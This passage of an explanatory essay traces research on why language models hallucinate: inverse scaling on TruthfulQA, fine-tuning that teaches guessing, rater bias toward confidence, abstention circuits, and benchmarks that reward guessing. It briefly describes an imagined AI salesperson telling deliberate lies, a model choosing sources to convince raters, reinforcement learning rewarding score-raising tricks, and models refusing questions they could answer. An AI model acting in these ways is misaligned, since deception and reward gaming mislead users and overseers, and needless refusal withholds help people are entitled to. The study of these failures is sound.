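| 175 billion, helpful prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

The larger GPT-3 models were less truthful, and the same was broadly true of the other model families. Lin and colleagues called this inverse scaling. A model that fits human text more closely will also be better at reproducing the popular misconceptions in it.

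This finding needs qualifying, because the smallest model often scored points with true but uninformative answers. Asked about smashing a mirror, it said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall steadily with size, and was higher in the largest model than in the smallest. Larger models tried to answer more often and usually repeated a misconception when they did. The helpful prompt worked mainly by making GPT-3 withhold answers, though it did not reduce the number that were both true and informative.

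Lin and colleagues also chose many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so the low scores are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the decline in truthfulness with model size does not seem to result from that selection. In GPT-Neo/J, a model family they had not used to filter questions, true answers fell from 43.6% in the smallest model to 26.8% in the largest. When they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, larger models did better. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning made little difference. These checks make imitation a convincing explanation for many of the errors.

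An invented birthday does not fit well into either of their categories. It is not an imitative falsehood, because no particular wrong date is common in human writing. It also differs from the multiplication example, where the model could have learned a rule, because the training text may not contain the date at all. Lin and colleagues expected scale to increase imitative falsehoods and reduce errors of learning, so a reader in 2021 could reasonably have expected larger models to fix invented facts. This was partly right for facts that appear in the training data, but a larger model has nothing more to learn from when the data does not contain the fact.

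### How later models changed the trend

The inverse trend did not hold for three newer models that other developers had tested. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues reported that at large sizes, all three improved with scale on the multiple-choice version of the test. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it had read a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without the trained-in prompt, the model got worse with size, as GPT-3 had. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 on human preferences to make InstructGPT. DeepMind had filtered the pretraining data for its 280-billion-parameter Gopher model more heavily for quality.

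Improvement was slow, however. Lin and colleagues extended the trend for InstructGPT and calculated that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for a person. They rightly doubted this extrapolation, which rested on three data points. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed a score close to 60% from a model that was certainly far smaller.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" suggested that scale alone was less promising than fine-tuning with objectives other than imitating web text. This advice held up much better than an extrapolation of the paper's scaling results. According to the GPT-4 report, the base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than the GPT-3.5 base model, and most of the gain came from post-training.

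### Two broader warnings

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), published a month after TruthfulQA, proposed standards for what AI systems may assert. It said developers should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Its summary listed imitating web text among the techniques that may lead to untruthful AI. The paper suggested filtering the training text, retrieving facts from trusted sources and reinforcement learning from human feedback as possible remedies.

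But they were mainly concerned with falsehoods selected to deceive. They imagined an AI salesperson that chose its statements for their effect on sales and could tell personalised lies to millions of people. They expected such systems to spread "over the coming years and decades". ChatGPT appeared thirteen months later, and its false answers did harm even though nobody had selected them to deceive.

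Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind gave the most complete advance account of hallucination in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (December 2021). They argued that a likely sentence need not be true, and that training text contains fiction and misinformation as well as facts. They added that even a model trained only on true sentences, including "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", which may be false.

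This is the core of the argument that Kalai and Vempala later made precise. Weidinger and colleagues did not work out how often such falsehoods would occur, or connect them to the number of facts that appear only once in the training data, but they concluded that larger models would not fully solve the problem. They also cited a finding that GPT-3, when asked for a fact about a rare place, often gave a common name such as "America" instead.

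They also suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time might be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had discussed a disinformation bot that wrote reliable text 99% of the time and gibberish otherwise, and concluded that its operator would still need a person to check the output. The cases differ because an operator who knows about the errors can check for them, while a member of the public who has seen 50 correct answers probably won't.

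Weidinger and colleagues wrote a sample exchange in which a model supports bad marital advice with an invented study, giving an author, year and percentage. They labelled it as fabricated information, but the example appears under the risk of encouraging unethical acts, and they did not discuss invented references as a separate problem.

### References in WebGPT

In the same month, OpenAI announced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. OpenAI said that GPT-3 tended to hallucinate in tasks that required obscure real-world knowledge. Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT to issue commands such as opening a page or quoting a passage. The software saved each quoted passage with its page title, and WebGPT then wrote an answer that cited the saved passages.

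This design prevented WebGPT from inventing the sources it collected, though it could still misread them or choose bad ones. The researchers wanted references mainly so that human raters could judge an answer without doing their own research. They also warned that citations could make a wrong answer look authoritative, and that a more capable model might choose sources because raters would find them convincing. WebGPT's answers on TruthfulQA were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, clearly better than GPT-3 but still well below the human scores.

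Nakano and colleagues adopted TruthfulQA's distinction between falsehoods that result from the training objective and those that result from failing to achieve it, and classed most hallucinations as the second kind. That would be correct if training data were unlimited, but the birthday calculation shows that a model can fit real training text as well as possible and still invent dates.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

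On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science trained mainly on papers, textbooks and reference works. Meta's website warned that language models can hallucinate even when trained on high-quality data, and are more likely to do so about ideas with fewer citations. Users quickly used the demo to generate authoritative-sounding articles full of false claims, some with references to papers that did not exist. According to The Decoder, scientists protested over both reliability and security. Meta withdrew the demo after three days.

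Galactica was a practical test of whether better training text would make a model reliable. Scientific papers contain errors, but they do not contain all the plausible citations to nonexistent papers that a model can generate. Meta had described hallucination and the conditions that made it more likely, but it evidently misjudged how people would react.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Its launch post put at the head of the list of limitations that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix:

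- Reinforcement learning had no source of truth. The reward came from people's preferences, and they could not check everything.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions that it could answer correctly.
- Supervised fine-tuning misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, whereas the person writing the example knows other things. Researchers had been making this argument since 2021.

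All three difficulties concern post-training, so they explain why the available repairs were weak, not why a base model invents facts. Making a model more cautious does involve a trade-off, but its severity depends on how well the model can predict whether its answers are correct. If its predictions were perfect, it could decline only the questions it would get wrong.

On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, MIT Technology Review (2022) reported that there was no way to train a large language model to tell fact from fiction. That was too strong, because Kadavath and colleagues had shown four months earlier that models could learn, with some success, to predict whether they would answer correctly. John Schulman of OpenAI told the magazine that within a few months the company might give ChatGPT the ability to look things up, as WebGPT could. OpenAI announced a browsing tool in March 2023, but it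 had launched ChatGPT without one even though WebGPT already worked and cited real pages.

### Grading the statements

The table grades each statement by what it said about false answers, whatever its merits on other subjects.

| Statement | Kind of failure | Mechanism | Scale | Resistance to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Falsehood in general | Partly: errors in the training text | No | No: expected accuracy to improve |
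| Petroni and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | No | No |
| Roberts and colleagues, 2020 | Invented answers | Mostly: unsure model, no guarantee of learning a fact | No | No |
| OpenAI on GPT-3, 2020 | Inaccuracy, in passing | Partly: no access to the facts | No | Partly: limits of pure prediction |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Fluent text mistaken for informed text | Too general | No | Only by implication |
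| Lin and colleagues, 2021 | Repeated human errors | Yes, for those errors | Measured only on chosen questions | Yes: scale alone would not help |
| Evans and colleagues, 2021 | Repeated errors and strategic falsehoods | Partly | Expected wide use, but gradually | Partly |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Repeated and invented | Yes | Harm, but no rate | Yes: scale would not be enough |
| OpenAI on WebGPT, 2021 | Invented facts | Yes: obscure knowledge | No | Partly: search would help |
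| Meta on Galactica, 2022 | Invented facts | Yes: rarely cited ideas | No | Partly: good data would not be enough |
| OpenAI on ChatGPT, 2022 | Plausible falsehoods | For post-training only | No | Yes |

Nobody estimated how often a chatbot would give false answers in ordinary use. The evidence was also stronger that models would repeat human errors than that they would invent specifics. Work on repeated errors included a benchmark, a mechanism and a test of rival explanations, while work on invented specifics offered correct remarks and a good example about a cat, but no comparable measurement. A developer who had read everything in the table would have known that a large language model would invent facts, especially obscure ones, but could have thought this mattered a lot or very little.

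Researchers also warned about many other risks. Weidinger and colleagues described 21, and misinformation was only one group of these. OpenAI spent much of 2019 preparing for misuse of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues had found minimal evidence of such misuse by that November, and OpenAI had seen no successful malicious deployments when it published the GPT-3 paper six months later. OpenAI had watched malicious users closely, but it gave the risk to honest users who believed what they read only a line in the model card.

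## How fine-tuning can teach a model to answer beyond its knowledge

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it acknowledged that fine-tuning on sample answers can mislead a model, because the people who write the answers know things the model does not. (Here, a model "knows" a fact if it can usually produce it when asked.) In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a lecture at Berkeley, Schulman (2023) explained how such training can encourage hallucination.

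According to The Decoder, he compared two questions about *Star Wars*. The first asks for its genre. The pretraining text almost certainly connects *Star Wars* with science fiction, so training the model to answer "Sci-Fi" teaches it to answer questions with what it has already learned. The second asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the pretraining text never mentioned this film, training the model on the correct answer, "Solo", still makes that answer more probable, although the model has nothing to base it on.

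The model can fit the Han Solo example by memorising it, which does little harm. It can also fit the example by raising the probability of confidently naming a film whenever a question asks for one, and on other questions the film will often be wrong. The developers cannot easily prevent this, because the two *Star Wars* examples look alike in the data and nobody has recorded which facts the model has learned.

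Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite error. If a writer answers "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, training teaches the model to withhold information it has.

As in the birthday example, a model that imitates writers whose knowledge gaps are unrelated to its own will abstain as often as they do, regardless of what it knows. Suppose the writers answer 95% of questions and the model knows the answers to 60%. Given 1,000 new questions of the same kind, the model will invent answers to about 380 of the 400 it doesn't know and withhold answers to about 30 of the 600 it does. It would avoid both errors only if the writers answered exactly the questions it can answer.

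### Imitating someone who knows more

Leo Gao had made this argument in late 2021 in a post called *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a system by maximum likelihood to reproduce what an expert did. An expert who already has the relevant information rarely asks for it. A model that imitates the expert also rarely asks, and then has to act without the information. Gao expressed the result as

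P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

where x is the response, h is the information that the expert had, and the sum covers every possible h. Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then responding as if the guess were an observation. For the film question, the model in effect draws a title at random from the plausible ones and states it as flatly as someone who has seen the film.

Gao thought the worst feature of this failure was that it gives no warning. A developer can try to put everything the expert knew into the prompt, but the model makes up whatever is missing. He also described the reverse case, in which a model that is better at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates still uses a calculator as often as they did.

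The word "miscalibrated" in Gao's title refers to wording that is far more confident than the model's knowledge justifies. This is consistent with the earlier argument that maximum-likelihood training makes a model calibrated, because that argument is about the probabilities the model assigns. A model that gives each of 365 birthdays an equal probability is well calibrated about dates, but each of its possible answers states a date without any hedge.

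He also pointed out that prompting GPT-3 to behave like an agent relies on the same kind of imitation, with examples from the pretraining text. His argument therefore applies to pretraining as well as fine-tuning, and the birthday calculation is a special case of it. The main difference is that in fine-tuning, developers choose a much smaller set of examples and could, in principle, match them to what the model knows.

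Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind had analysed a related problem a little earlier, in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out how the expert knew. When the model has to choose, it can only pick at random, with each box equally likely. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because every choice in the records led to one, even though the correct probability is still one half.

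Gao's argument is about the model's guess, while Ortega and colleagues focused mainly on what the model infers from that guess. In their fast-food example, a chatbot writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence about the menu. The two problems can combine, since a model that invents a film title may go on to invent a director and a cast to match. As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues proposed a calculation that counts outside observations as evidence about where the prize was, but treats the model's own choices as interventions, which provide no such evidence.

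### Schulman's remedy

Schulman proposed correcting the imitation problem in two stages. First, fine-tuning examples should include answers that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, so that the model learns how to write them. Reinforcement learning should then teach it when to use them. This could work because, as Kadavath and colleagues had found, models can partly predict whether they will answer correctly.

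Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expanded on Schulman's argument and explained that the stages belong in this order because reinforcement learning can only reward "I don't know" if the model sometimes produces it. Goldberg suggested a high reward for correct answers, a lower one for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors, but warned that these are hard to balance. A model may also learn to abstain too often.

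He went further than Schulman's evidence allowed when he wrote that supervised fine-tuning "teaches the model to lie" and that the argument "provably holds". Whether the examples do harm depends on how the model generalises from them, which is an empirical question. Reinforcement learning is not enough by itself either, because if errors and abstentions earn the same reward, guessing can raise the model's reward but never lower it.

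Gao had already raised a broader difficulty. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for matching its confidence to its knowledge, but it also rewards any trick that raises the score. Developers usually limit such tricks with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Gao noted that this penalty discourages useful changes in confidence as much as any other change.

Schulman's argument also led him to expect that small models such as Alpaca would hallucinate more because they learned from answers written by OpenAI's larger models, which knew more facts. Goldberg added that a small model might also copy the larger model's abstentions on questions that the small model could have answered.

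### Fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when fine-tuning includes facts new to the model. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and simple questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They first asked the base model each question with ten different prompts, recording its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was true of 36% of the facts.

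The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, its accuracy was almost the same whether or not the data included the unknown facts. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and the unknown facts had seriously reduced its accuracy on other questions.

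They also fine-tuned separate models on one category of facts at a time. Their accuracy was as follows.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Questions the base model always got right, best stopping point | The same questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
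| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The model that learned only unknown facts eventually gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions the base model had always answered correctly. All of its training examples were true, so errors in the data cannot explain this.

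A simple formula described the results well across different mixtures and training times:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts the model has fitted, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has fitted. If half the examples are unknown facts, learning all of those facts lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. The effect was smaller on seven types of question that did not appear in fine-tuning, where the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0.

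These results show that learning new facts can make a model worse at recalling old ones. They are less direct evidence that it learns to answer without knowledge, because all the examples had substantive answers and Gekhman and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. They mostly measured false answers to questions the model should have answered correctly, while the imitation argument predicts false answers to questions where it should have abstained.

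A different mechanism could produce that result. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that, after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. For example, Gekhman and colleagues' data included the unknown fact that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County. A model that has just learned this might start to say other places are in Hubbard County.

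Katie Kang and colleagues came closer to testing the imitation argument in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They fine-tuned models on trivia and multiple-choice questions and varied the answers given for the unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar test questions, the models tended to respond as those examples had taught them to, guessing if the training answers were specific and abstaining if they were "I don't know". This supports the argument's central step and shows that fine-tuning on examples need not cause the problem. A developer can first test what the base model knows, then write suitable answers, such as "I don't know", for the questions it can't answer.

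Testing what a model knows is easier for a trivia question than for a page of medical advice, which may contain dozens of facts. The test also has to be repeated for each new base model, because a larger model knows more, and old training examples that decline to answer may teach it to withhold answers it knows.

### What raters reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can correct the imitation problem only if the people who compare answers notice invented facts. Schulman said that the method relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". Raters cannot check every claim, as OpenAI admitted at ChatGPT's launch, and they can easily miss one false statement in a long answer, just as they could miss one mistake in 100 lines of code.

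He also identified a weakness in the reward model, which could predict which of two answers people would prefer but gave little information about how much better it was. Teaching a model when to hedge requires finer distinctions. An answer with a slightly wrong date and one with an invented medical study may both lose to a correct answer, though the invented study does much more harm.

OpenAI had earlier seen signs with WebGPT that training on human judgements was beginning to break down as a way to make models truthful. Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, reported these signs in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, although he still expected the approach to help a great deal.

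Later studies found more direct evidence of a preference for confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that the human comparisons developers use for post-training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Jixuan Leng and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality.

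The preference is often sensible, because a correct answer is more useful without a needless "I may be wrong." The preference causes trouble when raters cannot tell a correct answer from a false one, because confidence is then one of the few differences they can see. The findings make it likely that human feedback rewards some unjustified confidence, but they do not show how much of a finished chatbot's hallucination comes from it.

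### Names that the model recognises

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied what determines whether the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model answers a question or abstains. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default in response to questions. When a question contained a familiar name, other features suppressed this default and the model answered.

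The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. The researchers then artificially activated the features for known answers while the model was processing the question about Batkin, and it answered that he played chess. This is strong evidence that these features helped control whether the model answered, because the researchers changed the features while keeping the question the same.

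This mechanism could explain why a chatbot declines to answer questions about unknown people but invents facts about slightly famous ones. A name may be common enough in the training data to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, while the fact requested is too rare for the model to have learned. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write.

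A model that abstains by default almost certainly learned to do so in post-training, because pretraining does little to teach a model to decline questions. Post-training had therefore given Claude a partial defence against hallucination, and the false answers came when that defence switched off too easily. But the researchers traced selected prompts in one model, so their work does not show how often this happens or whether other developers' models work the same way.

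### A circuit for answering or abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Some of the test questions had no definite answer, while others came with a passage or documents that lacked the information needed to answer them.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a raw score. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score of any token that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know", from the highest score of any other token. A positive difference means that the model is about to answer, and the sign matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The difference was also generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could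 not answer, even when they answered them.

The researchers then searched for the parts of each model that affected this difference most. In a typical model, these were about 5% of the parts examined. Those that made the model more likely to answer tended to act in earlier layers, and those that made it more likely to abstain in later ones. On many unanswerable questions, the later parts reduced the model's tendency to answer but did not reverse it.

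Strengthening or removing these parts had the following effects, on average across the models.

- Moderately strengthening the parts that favoured abstaining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%.
- Moderately strengthening the parts that favoured answering reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0%, but raised answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 41.8%.
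- Removing the parts that favoured abstaining turned 17.1% of cases from abstaining to answering, and 7.8% the other way.
- Removing the parts that favoured answering also made the models answer more. It turned 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way.

The last result seems odd because the name that Nguyen and colleagues gave these parts, "commitment-promoting", describes only part of their role. The researchers had selected parts that favoured answering more strongly for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. Without them, the models were worse at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

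Making a model more cautious or bolder reduced one kind of error but increased the other. A small additional network that used the circuit's activity as input correctly predicted whether the model should answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models' own scores, and reduced needless abstentions to 12.7%. The improvement was smaller, at 6.9 percentage points, on two sets of questions not used in its training. The method also worked for two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

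The study shows that models can hold useful information about whether to answer without fully using it. The imitation argument would lead us to expect this, because writers' examples do not teach a model to consult that information. But Nguyen and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions, so they cannot say whether fine-tuning produced the imbalance. They also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, including invented birthdays and most invented references.

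### Wrong answers from a model that has the facts

Missing knowledge does not explain every false answer. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out, and the model had to choose between them. In one of the paper's illustrations, the physicist did not formulate special relativity, and the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may choose Einstein because his name is strongly associated with relativity, even though the question excludes him.

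The researchers also asked two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. With little time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of the main questions. In 61% of those errors, it answered both separate questions correctly. For the other models and settings, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but probably not most.

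More reasoning greatly reduced some models' error rates. Claude's fell to 6.2% and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 37.2% to 10.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose slightly from 2.5% to 3.2%. When the researchers supplied both scientists' profiles, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time, and most made no errors. The models could evidently compare the scientists but often failed to supply the right facts themselves.

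Hu and colleagues suggested that frequent associations in the pretraining data had overridden the deciding fact. They tested the simplest version of this idea, that models tend to choose the more famous name, but every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They then proposed that the relevant associations were between particular people and particular awards, institutions or fields. This is plausible, but they could not inspect the pretraining data to check it.

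These errors limit what the imitation argument can explain. Teaching a model to abstain when it lacks a fact would not help much if the model has the fact and fails to use it. But the experiment cannot show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the questions were designed to provoke confusion and the models had to choose one of two names.

### Whether post-training helps overall

Fine-tuning on examples can encourage hallucination, according to the imitation argument, but the finished chatbot may still hallucinate less than its base model. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT compared it with its base model, GPT-3, on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made things up in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%.

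One reader of Goldberg's essay cited this paper as an objection to its argument. In the paper's results, models with supervised fine-tuning alone hallucinated less than both the base models and the models that had gone through reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning on examples taught models to invent things and reinforcement learning corrected it, the models with supervised fine-tuning alone should have hallucinated more than both. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only in the largest model.

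The objection refutes any claim that supervised fine-tuning always increases hallucination. It is weaker against Schulman's argument, because the person who writes a sample summary and the model that imitates it both have the source text, so the writer relies much less on knowledge the model lacks. Goldberg restricted the argument to questions a model must answer from its own knowledge.

There is evidence that post-training can help with those questions too. Most of GPT-4's improvement on TruthfulQA came from post-training, although many of the benchmark's questions test popular misconceptions rather than missing facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on facts the model already knew improved accuracy, and that training on unknown facts did little harm if it stopped early. Claude's default of declining to answer is another benefit of post-training. However, reinforcement learning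 made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

Post-training probably makes chatbots more accurate overall than base models with the same knowledge, while preserving or strengthening their tendency to guess when they don't know the answer. Fine-tuning does not create this tendency, since a base model would also invent a stranger's birthday. Fine-tuning could remove it, but training a model to imitate people who know more than it does is a poor way to do so.

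### When the mechanism could have been inferred

A researcher could have reached the imitation argument by 2020. Studies of summarising had already shown that networks learn to add facts that their input lacks, and Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer had warned that a model answering from memory hallucinated when it was unsure. The researcher still had to notice that a fact could be missing from the model's memory just as it could be missing from an article.

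Few people had a practical reason to take that step before developers began turning general language models into assistants. Even in 2021, a contributor to the online discussion *AMA on Truthful AI* knew of models fine-tuned to answer general-knowledge questions correctly, but of none fine-tuned to avoid falsehoods. A model can answer more questions correctly by attempting more of them, even if some of its answers are false.

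Gao published the argument about a year before ChatGPT. He was partly explaining errors he had already seen in GPT-2 and GPT-3, so his post was only partly a prediction. But it gave a mechanism, described the reverse error and predicted that the problem would continue in much more capable models trained in the same way. Kang and colleagues later found that the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning examples shape how a model responds to unfamiliar questions, which also fits his argument well.

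A developer in 2021 could not have predicted from the argument how much harm a given set of examples would do. The harm depends on how many of the facts are new to the model and how long training continues, and Gekhman and colleagues did not measure those effects until 2024.

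## Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge. Developers have known this for years and have had ways to reduce the problem, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage them from using these methods. Most tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

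Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 right, and scores about 70. A leaderboard would rank the guesser first, although it gave about 30 false answers and the other model gave none. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would score about 40 and the other model would still score 60.

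The advantage of guessing doesn't depend on the 25%. OpenAI's 2025 preprint includes a short proof, described there as trivial. The model doesn't know the answer key, but under every possible key, at least one answer other than an abstention earns a point. Because the number of possible answers is finite, at least one of them must have some chance of being right. An abstention always scores zero, so the best guess has a higher expected score, even if it is a guess at someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The same is true for a model that can search the web when the search doesn't settle the question.

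### Setting the penalty

Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error costs L points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to score p − L(1 − p) by answering. This is more than zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. With no penalty for wrong answers, it is zero, so any guess is worthwhile. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 point, 75% with 3 points and 90% with 9 points. In the example with 100 questions, a penalty of a third of a point would make guessing and abstaining equally good. A tester can create the same incentives without a penalty by giving t points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

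No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. In the published rules for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but does not specify how much better each is than the next.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an open rubric, which means stating the scoring rule in the question itself. Like a student in an exam, the model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They add in the preprint that an unstated penalty favors bold models if it is low and cautious ones if it is high, whereas with a stated penalty, one model could be best at every level. Testers could also check whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

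### An audit of ten benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, the preprint examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards as of mid-2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests, and three tests appear on both. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are tests with their own leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
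|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Software checks each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Real user requests | Language model gives 1–10 | Partial |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
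| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | Repair passes the tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match | None |

Even WildBench may score a false answer higher than "I don't know". Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct.

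The audit is good evidence that the best-known tests give little or no credit for abstaining. Developers clearly care about these tests, since Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on several of them. But ten benchmarks from four chosen leaderboards are not a representative sample. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, including one on social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer.

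Few of the ten benchmarks test whether a model remembers obscure facts. A wrong answer in algebra or a failed software fix is not much like an invented birthday. If these benchmarks encourage models to invent birthdays, it is probably because a habit of always answering carries over from one kind of question to another, which the audit does not test.

Some benchmarks measure hallucination directly, but OpenAI's preprint argues that adding more would not be enough. It contrasts hallucination with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of answers. A developer can fix that habit with one dedicated test, because avoiding the word does not lower scores on other tests, but a model that abstains more often will lose points on most of them.

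### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI researchers published in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. Graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but developers often report only the share marked correct.

OpenAI's 2025 post compared two of its small models on this test. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, a version of GPT-5-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

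Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison again for their *Nature* article and added an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction reversed the ranking by accuracy. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained more, not because it knew less. Its abstentions were also well chosen. Without the instruction, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. With the instruction, it answered an additional 62% or so of the test's questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

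If each error lost one point and the models were given no instruction, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 out of 100 and o4-mini about −56. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score zero, higher than both.

### Four models and a consistency check

The main experiment in the *Nature* article tests whether the choice of scoring rule would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave all the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

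The table shows average scores per question. With no penalty for errors, the score is the accuracy. With a penalty of one point per error, it is the share of correct answers minus the share of errors.

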